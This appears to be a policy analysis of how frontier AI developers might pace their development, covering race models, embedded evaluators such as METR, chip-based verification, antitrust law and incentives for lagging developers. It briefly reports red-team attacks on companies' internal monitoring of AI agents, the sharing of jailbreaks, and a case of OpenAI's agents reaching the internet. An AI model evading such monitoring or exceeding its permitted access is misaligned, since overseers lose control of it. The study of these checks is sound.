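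If every team knows every capability, the leader picks a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. A team that knows it is nearly tied cuts almost all its precautions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, can't react to a close race in this way, so they all choose the same, safer level. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

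| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when developers know neither their own strength nor their rivals', but no real developer knows so little. For companies that know their own strength, learning their rivals' strength raises the risk when enmity is high and can lower it when enmity is modest.

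The two approaches disagree because they assume different uses for information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams race once and have no agreement to enforce, so a team can use news about a rival only to decide how hard to push. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can respond to what they learn, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. So an evaluator should report whether a company has kept to a limit, and say as little as possible about how close it is to its rivals. If an evaluator published a ranking of unreleased models, every company would learn of any near-tie, and Armstrong and colleagues worry about companies having that information. They also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

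*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. Two states compete, and a parameter m sets how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 60 per cent of the time if m is 2 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. A state that learns its rival's capability may find that the two are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless a small lead nearly decides the race. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

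Developers can also make information less dangerous by making defeat less harmful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give away part of any enormous profit. If firms promise half and consider the donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by three-eighths. The leader with an advantage of 0.2 then chooses a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2. Firms that later learn each other's capabilities rarely want to abandon the pledge, though a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

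### Evaluators inside the companies

In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would use their ongoing access to check that a company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess its models independently. Holland & Knight reports that he compared this to American banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks and can see their data. A company can begin without a rival's agreement, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

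METR had already worked inside Anthropic before this pledge. The record since early 2026 includes several kinds of access:

| Work in 2026 | Company | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | The most capable internal models, with their raw written reasoning |
| Attack on internal monitoring, published in March | Anthropic | One METR employee for three weeks, on part of the system |
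| Attack on internal monitoring, published in October | OpenAI | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, for three weeks |
| Reviews published in October and November | Anthropic | Two sections of the company's August risk report |

Both three-week visits found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents. Outsiders testing only a released model could hardly have found them. But the visits were temporary, and METR's list of published work up to 5 November includes no permanent placement at either company.

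For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. According to METR, the companies had no editorial control over the conclusions. METR also states in the report that, apart from noted exceptions, it left out nothing important to its conclusions at the companies' request. Readers can therefore tell whether important evidence was withheld, although they can't check that evidence themselves.

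METR published the report in May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. That is quick enough for a study of general risks, but to support an agreement on speed, an evaluator would have to warn the other companies soon after a breach. The companies would first need a common limit for the evaluator to check.

METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The Audacious Project, which channels large charitable donations, supported it in 2024. With donations, an evaluator doesn't have to depend on fees from the companies it judges, but donors may not want to pay for permanent teams at every developer. Anthropic has proposed a law that would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. The evaluator's fee would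 itself be a financial tie. To partly address this, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies under the proposal, so that a developer can't choose the most lenient one.

### Checks on chips and data centres

Evaluators depend on what a company shows them. A chip count is harder to evade than an evaluation, because frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised processors that only a few companies can make. If governments registered each chip when it left the factory, inspectors could visit data centres to check that the chips were still there.

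Chips could also record what they do. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally save a trace of the model weights they hold in memory. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and an inspector would check that the recorded training could have produced those weights. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden training run used 2 per cent of all registered chips, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however many chips were registered. The check would miss unregistered chips.

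Such records could show that a company had kept to a limit on the size of its training runs. They would be less useful for checking a limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, like the one in Gan's model, because they can't be used to distinguish safety experiments from capability experiments. An evaluator who can talk to the researchers has a better chance of telling the two apart. Evaluators and chip records would therefore work best together, with the records used to check whether the company had told the evaluator about all its large training runs.

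Chip-based checks are further from use than embedded evaluators. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running, but Nvidia built this feature to protect customers from intruders and cloud providers. An arms-control inspector has to guard against the chip's owner, who can open the machine. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors. They could then forge the signed statements that such checks rely on, including those for Nvidia chips. Older chips would also need new software or replacement. *Pacing the Frontier* called for new tools for pacing, which suggests that the employees who signed it didn't think the existing ones were good enough.

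Counting buildings and chips needs less new technology, but inspectors would need a legal right to enter. Amodei leaves international inspection to the last of his three steps, which Holland & Knight calls the most distant and speculative.

### Captured evaluators, leaked secrets and absent rivals

An evaluator who works among a company's staff may come to share their views, hope for a job there, or fear losing access after a harsh report. In the earlier example, the evaluator cleared a careless company 20 per cent of the time. If that rises to 70 per cent, a clean report lifts the developer's estimate only from 50 to 58 per cent. This is below the 67 per cent it needs, so the report no longer affects its decision. Rotating evaluators between companies and having someone else accredit them would both help.

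Access is also useless if nobody acts on what the evaluator finds. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix its problems. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can only complain, publish or leave. The contract therefore needs to specify in advance which findings go to the government or to rivals without the company's consent.

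Evaluators who see several companies' secrets are an obvious target for spies. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive either time. A company can reduce the danger by letting evaluators examine models and documents only on its own machines. It could also have evaluators tell rivals only whether it has kept to a limit, which reveals fewer secrets than a full report and is less likely to set off a race.

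Monitoring can lose much of its value if even one developer refuses to take part. In the worked example, pacing fails if either firm can hide its progress for a year, even if the other is fully open. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part in METR's assessment. A careful company may also refuse in order to protect its secrets, so a refusal doesn't prove cheating. Rivals of a company that refuses would have to rely on satellite pictures, chip sales and the models it releases, which would reveal a large new data centre but not a better training method.

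Rivals can also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power among states that renounce nuclear weapons. The pact is self-enforcing, which is useful where no court could punish a breach. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

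## What competition law lets developers agree on

Even a pact that developers could monitor and enforce might be illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a shared promise to slow down can look like such an agreement. Developers have much more freedom to build tests together or to warn one another about attacks.

### How American courts judge agreements

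Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without weighing their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

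Felstead explains that a company that decides on its own to pause development does not break Section 1, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Rivals may also watch and react to one another, as long as each makes its own decision.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. A professional society that barred engineers from bidding against one another on price argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because, under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition and cannot accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous.

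The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement, and the department can also prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general can sue too, and *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement* (Primack, 2026) describes them as now America's top antitrust enforcers. Customers can also sue. If they win, they receive three times their loss, and a court can make any one member of the agreement pay the whole sum. For example, if an illegal slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $120 million, and a single developer could owe them $360 million.

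### Four agreements, from a shared test to a speed limit

Suppose two developers write a hacking test together and publish it. Each still decides what to release and when, so they compete as hard as before. A court would apply the rule of reason and probably find little harm to competition. The developers could still face legal trouble if their engineers discussed launch dates, or if the contract barred either company from building a better test.

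A vulnerability report is also easy to defend if it is purely technical. A prompt that gets past a model's safety training reveals nothing about prices or plans. A warning that an unreleased model is very good at hacking reveals more about the developer's plans, especially if it includes the model's March release date. The sender can leave out the date, and the recipient can keep the warning within its security team.

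Developers that exchange commercial secrets through an intermediary still risk breaking competition law. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly supplied private price and occupancy data to the same pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An industry body, or an evaluator who works inside several developers, would take a similar risk by passing release plans from one developer to another.

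How competition law treats a common release standard depends on how binding the standard is. If a body publishes a standard and each developer decides whether to follow it, courts will usually weigh its effects on competition. If the developers promise one another to withhold every model that fails, they have agreed to limit what customers can buy. How the standard is set also matters. In the 1980s a maker of steel electrical conduit recruited people to vote to exclude plastic conduit from a fire-safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to its conduct, even though the code dealt with safety.

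An agreed limit on capability growth is the riskiest of the four. Felstead sees a considerable risk that courts would treat a contract to pause as an output restriction and condemn it outright. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial.

Developers would have two arguments for the rule of reason. Courts hesitate to condemn unfamiliar arrangements outright, and an independent auditor applying objective tests would make the limit look less like a cartel. Even if the developers won that point, the engineers' case would still prevent them from counting fewer disasters as a benefit, and they would have to show that the limit helps competition. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would treat developers very differently if they invested jointly in safety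 research but each set their own timetables.

### What the existing routes protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their project, customers can recover only their actual loss, rather than three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably doesn't cover an agreement to pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

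The act also protects organisations that write standards, but not the companies that take part in their work. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures and a balance of interests, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to give outsiders real influence.

Companies that want an answer about a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan, and the department replies that it doesn't currently intend to challenge it, that it might well do so, or that it won't take a position. In 2000 it gave a favourable answer to a research institute for the electricity industry that wanted to help power companies exchange information on cyber threats. Such a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or customers, and the department can later change its position.

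In a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat data were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement is a useful template for reports of AI model vulnerabilities but doesn't necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

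An exemption passed by Congress is stronger, because the conduct it covers is not a violation at all. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange signs of cyberattacks or defences against them. This exemption would fit a warning about an attempt to steal model weights better than a warning about a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a virus. The Act's original term ended in September 2025, so its protection now depends on renewals by Congress. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would cover exchanges of information or assistance meant to reduce the risks of frontier models.

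| Route | Joint test | Vulnerability report | Release standard | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Research Act | Covered | Covered if part of a joint research contract | Protects the standards body only | Probably excluded |
| Business review letter | Available | Available | Available | Available, but approval is doubtful |
| 2014 statement | Not covered | Technical cyber threats | Not covered | Not covered |
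| 2015 act | Not covered | Cyber threats | Not covered | Not covered |
| Law Reform Institute's draft | Probably covered | Covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It also bans concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that an exchange of information can be enough for a case. But Article 101 exempts a restrictive agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

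Under the European Commission's guidelines on agreements between competitors, revised in 2023, joint research by competitors is generally exempt if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent and they don't limit output or sales. The largest AI developers may together exceed that share, and would then have to assess for themselves whether their project qualifies for the exception. Under the guidelines, standards rarely cause concern if anyone affected can help to write them, the process is transparent, companies remain free to ignore them and everyone can use them on fair terms.

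The guidelines also treat many sustainability agreements as harmless, whereas American enforcers are suspicious of them, according to Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026). The guidelines count limiting pollution, upholding human rights and ensuring animal welfare among the aims of sustainability but don't mention AI disasters, so developers can't be sure that the sustainability provisions would help them.

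Two decisions suggest which agreements the European Commission allows. In 1999 it let the makers of most of Europe's washing machines agree to stop selling the least efficient models, after estimating that the benefits to society were over seven times the extra cost to buyers. A common release standard would resemble that agreement. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though it accepted their work on shared technical parts, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Like the carmakers' agreement not to compete, a limit on AI capability would restrict technical development, so developers would have to prove that the extra safety satisfied the exception.

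### The dispute over a waiver

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in his September essay on pacing, asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* adds that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both. But the two requests are consistent, because a company that wants a binding law may also want permission to cooperate until Congress passes one.

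On the same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He pointed to the airline industry as a precedent (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). OpenAI evidently thought it could do at least some joint work without a waiver.

Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who oversees antitrust, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran antitrust enforcement at the department under President Biden, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

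These officials and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Exchanging threat reports is probably already lawful, as Kanter says, but that doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to advance. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, not just certain conversations.

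On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own. Their evidence looks thin, because the endorsements set no limit or date. They may also struggle to prove a loss. In another 2026 case, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's contracts had held back search engines, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better ones.

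Most of the antitrust experts quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 17 November 2026) opposed a formal exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance or quick review letters. One warned that even guidance should not invite officials to trade off competition against safety, partly because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

Developers also lack general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which Ferguson complained "left millions of businesses in the dark" (Berger, 2026, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*). The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but it is for prosecutors judging a company's internal compliance programme,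 according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

### Does legal doubt prevent safety work?

Developers have done much of the joint work without a waiver. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Competition law also doesn't explain well why OpenAI failed to warn other developers in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet, because a technical warning of that kind would have been easy to defend. If legal doubt had been the main obstacle to joint work, some developer would probably have asked the Justice Department for a meeting before mid-September.

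Doubt about the law reportedly still leads Forum members to share less about the copying of their models than they otherwise might. In April 2026, soon after Bloomberg reported on that exchange, the acting head of the department's antitrust division said that AI companies must not break the rules on sharing information (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Enforcement also depends on who holds office. Woodward recently ordered an investigation of television networks that had jointly suspended their pooled coverage of President Trump, and antitrust lawyers consider the basis for it thin, according to Hindustan Times' *How a Former Democrat Became Trump's Bulldog at the Justice Department*. A later administration could prosecute an agreement that this one tolerates, since the time limit for criminal cases is five years.

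Guidance would therefore help most with capability warnings and release standards, where cautious lawyers may now block lawful plans. It would help much less with a shared limit on development speed, because the law itself is the obstacle.

### Acting alone, or under orders

A developer that slows down alone avoids the antitrust risk but may fall behind its rivals. A pledge that takes effect only when rivals sign removes the risk of going first and requires the least trust, but it is among the riskiest designs legally because the signatures are clear evidence of an agreement. Inviting rivals to join can be risky even if none accepts, since the FTC has pursued companies for invitations to collude.

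If embedded evaluators tell rivals whether a company is keeping to a shared limit on the speed of AI development, a court could also treat their reports as part of an illegal agreement.

A law that orders every developer to slow down solves the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys it isn't conspiring with anyone. Developers can also lobby for such a law together, since the courts protect joint appeals to government. The subscribers suing four developers don't object to joint lobbying, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

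In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity from antitrust law without authority from Congress. The signatories of the White House Accord would therefore take a legal risk if they used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace of development, even with officials present.

The Defense Production Act may offer a way to get that authority without a new law. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. It is unclear whether slowing AI development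 would qualify as national defence.

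## How safety measures affect a developer that is behind

A law that makes every developer slow down or run the same tests burdens some much more than others. A developer that is behind may be able to overtake the leader only by taking risks that the leader doesn't need to take. It also has less to lose from an accident.

### What caution costs a follower

Suppose a leader with a business worth 500 and a follower with one worth 50 compete for a contract worth 100. Running a three-month safety test would make either developer 4 percentage points less likely to have an accident that destroys its own business. If both run the test, or neither does, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning the contract and the follower has a 20 per cent chance. If only one runs the test, it arrives late, and its chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points.

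| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value of existing business | 500 | 50 |
| Expected gain from fewer accidents | 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss on the contract | 10 | 10 |
| Best choice, whatever the rival does | Test | Skip the test |

When the leader tests and the follower doesn't, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning the contract and the follower has a 30 per cent chance. If a law then requires both to test, the follower loses 10 on the contract and gains 2 in safety, so it is 8 worse off. The leader is 10 better off because the follower can no longer save three months by skipping the tests. A leader can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that also protects the public. If the leader paid the follower 9 to accept the rule, each would be 1 better off than without it.

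A follower that is very far behind would run the test, because skipping it would barely improve its chance of winning. If skipping raised that chance only from 1 to 2 per cent, the follower would gain 1 in expected value from the contract and give up 2 in safety. The follower most likely to skip the test is close enough to win by doing so but unlikely to win otherwise.

### A race in the laboratory

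Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a similar race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, matched them in pairs and based their main analysis on 338 of them. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each choice also earned points:

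| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or tied players split them. A winner or tied player could then lose everything they had earned. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

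In a nine-round race, a player who makes the same choice every time can expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 per cent, a player who sticks to one choice does best by making the same choice as the rival, as in the stag hunt.

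Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players didn't choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. They did choose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent.

In later, exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was that players who had just made a safe choice had about 1.9 times the odds of making an unsafe one next if their rival had just been unsafe. In another analysis, which accounted for differences between pairs, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

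The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to be unsafe. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback, so anyone certain to lose earned more from unsafe choices.

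Fernández Domingos and Han then modelled a population of players who imitate successful strategies. They included four:

- always safe;
- always unsafe;
- safe at first, then copying the rival's last choice;
- unsafe at first, then copying the rival's last choice.

When success strongly influenced imitation, the always-unsafe strategy did best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the copying strategy that starts unsafe did best at 60 per cent, and the copying strategy that starts safe did best at 90 per cent. But success had very little influence on imitation in the version of the model that best fitted people's choices. The four strategies are compatible with the data, but the fit is weak evidence that people chose them because they were successful.

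The experiment's most useful finding for companies is that carelessness may spread from one rival to another. The experiment can't show how companies treat a shared disaster, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Language models would be poor substitutes for the human participants. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same race, reports that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

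### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, models when the state that is behind takes a risk that both states share. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology successfully. Each state's knowledge starts between level 1 and level 3 and rises at random over time. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, each attempt to deploy carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster with the most powerful version and a 1 per cent risk with the weaker one.

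In a simplified race between two developers, the follower values winning at 0, a disaster at −1 and losing at −e, where e is the enmity between the two. The follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance that nothing happens and it loses later. With an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying −0.5, so it deploys. With an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying −0.35, so it waits. Even with an enmity of 0.6, the follower waits if its technology hardly works. If its chance of winning were only 3 per cent and the risk of disaster still 20 per cent, deploying would be worth about −0.66, which is worse than the −0.6 from waiting.

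When enmity is high and the follower's technology is fairly good, a race with a follower is more dangerous than a race between equals. A follower that catches up can reach the same performance with a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, a race between equals is more dangerous, because a developer that was behind would have held back. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with more than two competitors. A leader may also rush to finish before a reckless follower causes a disaster.

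The model assumes that research moves at a fixed pace and that nobody drops out of the race, so a company short of money may not behave as the model predicts. Enmity may also be lower between companies than between hostile states, since a losing company's staff and investors can usually move elsewhere.

### Giving safety knowledge to a rival

A leader that shares a safety technique makes what its rival already does less dangerous, but it may also persuade the rival to do something riskier. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the follower can hold back as long as its most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 17 per cent. Below that, both sides always deploy their most powerful versions. A technique that cuts the risk from 19 to 15 per cent would therefore lead a follower that had been holding back to deploy its most powerful version. This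 is another case of the compensation effect, which here can outweigh the whole safety gain.

The overall risks below are from the same example, once both developers are at the middle stage of knowledge. Each figure is for the safest stable outcome, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent risk per attempt.

| Risk of the most powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
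|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is low, the first improvement raises the overall risk from 9 to 16 per cent, because both rivals switch from the weaker version to the most powerful one. The technique would have to bring the risk below about 8 per cent to make the race safer than it was at the start. When enmity is high, every improvement lowers the risk, because the rivals were already using the most powerful version.

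A leading developer gains by sharing safety knowledge with a rival that is already risking an accident. If the rival is holding back for fear of one, a modest safety improvement can hurt the leader by bringing the rival back into the race and making a disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their work until it reduces the risk substantially, or focus on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that competitors choose it instead.

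Sharing enough to let a bitter rival catch up could make the race safer for everyone else, but the leader might refuse because it would lose its lead. Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against treating their results as general advice to help one side or the other. They find reducing enmity more reliable, since in their model it never raises the lowest achievable risk.

### How many developers, and how rich

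A third or fourth developer can change the incentives of the others even if it is unlikely to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan also finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers, provided the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same.

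Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. When there are fewer firms than this, they expect to benefit from AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This also explains how a company can race while sincerely asking for regulation.

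The critical number of firms matters to anyone who wants to help a developer that is behind. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because firms can afford more safety as well as more speed. Above it, more resources raise the risk. Jensen and colleagues likewise found in their model that cheap computing power for one developer can help or harm, depending on how much safety costs.

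In this model, mergers or limits on the number of competitors would sometimes reduce the risk. Developers that are behind would object, since they are the most likely to disappear. A cautious, publicly funded developer could also reduce the risk, even though it would add a competitor, because it would have less reason to hurry and private rivals would respond by slowing down.

### Four measures and the gap

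A free safety tool is the easiest measure for a follower to accept. In the contract example, suppose the leader develops software that shortens the test, so that a developer that tests alone lowers its chance of winning the contract by only one percentage point. If the leader gives the software away, the follower loses 1 by testing and gains 2, so it tests. The leader's chance of winning rises from 79 to 80 per cent. The gap between them hardly changes, and both are better off. A leader has reason to keep the tool private if it also makes models more capable, or if it might lead a cautious rival to deploy something dangerous.

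If the leader sells a licence instead, the follower will pay no more than 1. At a higher price, it skips the test, which makes an accident more likely. Licensing lets the leader attach conditions, such as a ban on using the tool to improve capabilities, and withdraw the tool after a breach. But a follower may refuse to depend on a competitor that could raise the price or cut off access. If the tool runs on the leader's servers, the follower would also have to show its unreleased models to the leader.

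A limit that applies to all developers can either preserve the gap between them or close it. Suppose the leader is at 10 units of capability and the follower is at 8, and each gains one unit a month at full speed. If a rule halves both speeds, the gap stays at two units, but the follower needs four months instead of two to reach the leader's current level. If a rule instead bars everyone from passing 12 units until safety improves, the leader has to stop after two months, and the follower catches up two months later. Followers therefore have reason to refuse the first rule, and leaders have reason to refuse the second. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also lets a follower catch up, which makes it easier for a follower to accept.

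A company's rank doesn't reliably predict its public position. Neither xAI nor Meta was among the three leading American developers in autumn 2026, yet Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for pacing and Mark Zuckerberg opposed it.

Disclosing capabilities can make a race less intense if developers have been overestimating one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a competitor that overrates its rival spends too much on capability. But a follower that publishes weak results may lose investors and recruits. A leader loses more if disclosure includes its methods. In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately removed the reason to race because nobody could stay ahead. A leader would refuse to publish for the same reason. Stafford and colleagues add that greater openness could turn a harmless follower into one capable enough to gamble.

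| Measure | Who gains | Who has reason to refuse | What could bring them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools | Both | A leader whose tool also improves capabilities | Release of the safety parts only |
| Licensed tools | Mainly the owner | A follower that fears a high price or dependence | A neutral licensor and guaranteed access |
| Common speed limit | The leader, if the limit preserves the gap | The follower | Time to catch up, computing power or a share of profits |
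| Disclosure of capabilities | Developers that overrated their rivals, and followers that learn new methods | A weak follower, or a leader with secrets | Reports to an independent evaluator only; for a follower, access to the leader's model |

### Paying a follower to join

Cash is the simplest compensation, but a follower may not trust the leader to keep paying. *The IAEA Solution* explains how such a deal can fail. While the follower stays out of the race, the leader pulls further ahead, until the follower can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to pay. A follower that foresees this will start racing before that point. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying even earlier, so the two may never agree at all. If the developers are companies, an American court could also treat paying a rival to stay out of a market as an illegal division of that market.

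Sharing technology can persuade a follower not to race when cash payments fail. In the bargain the paper describes, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the follower holds back in return. This keeps the gap between them constant, so the follower can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing. In one example, both sides accept the bargain when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the follower prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers not to share.

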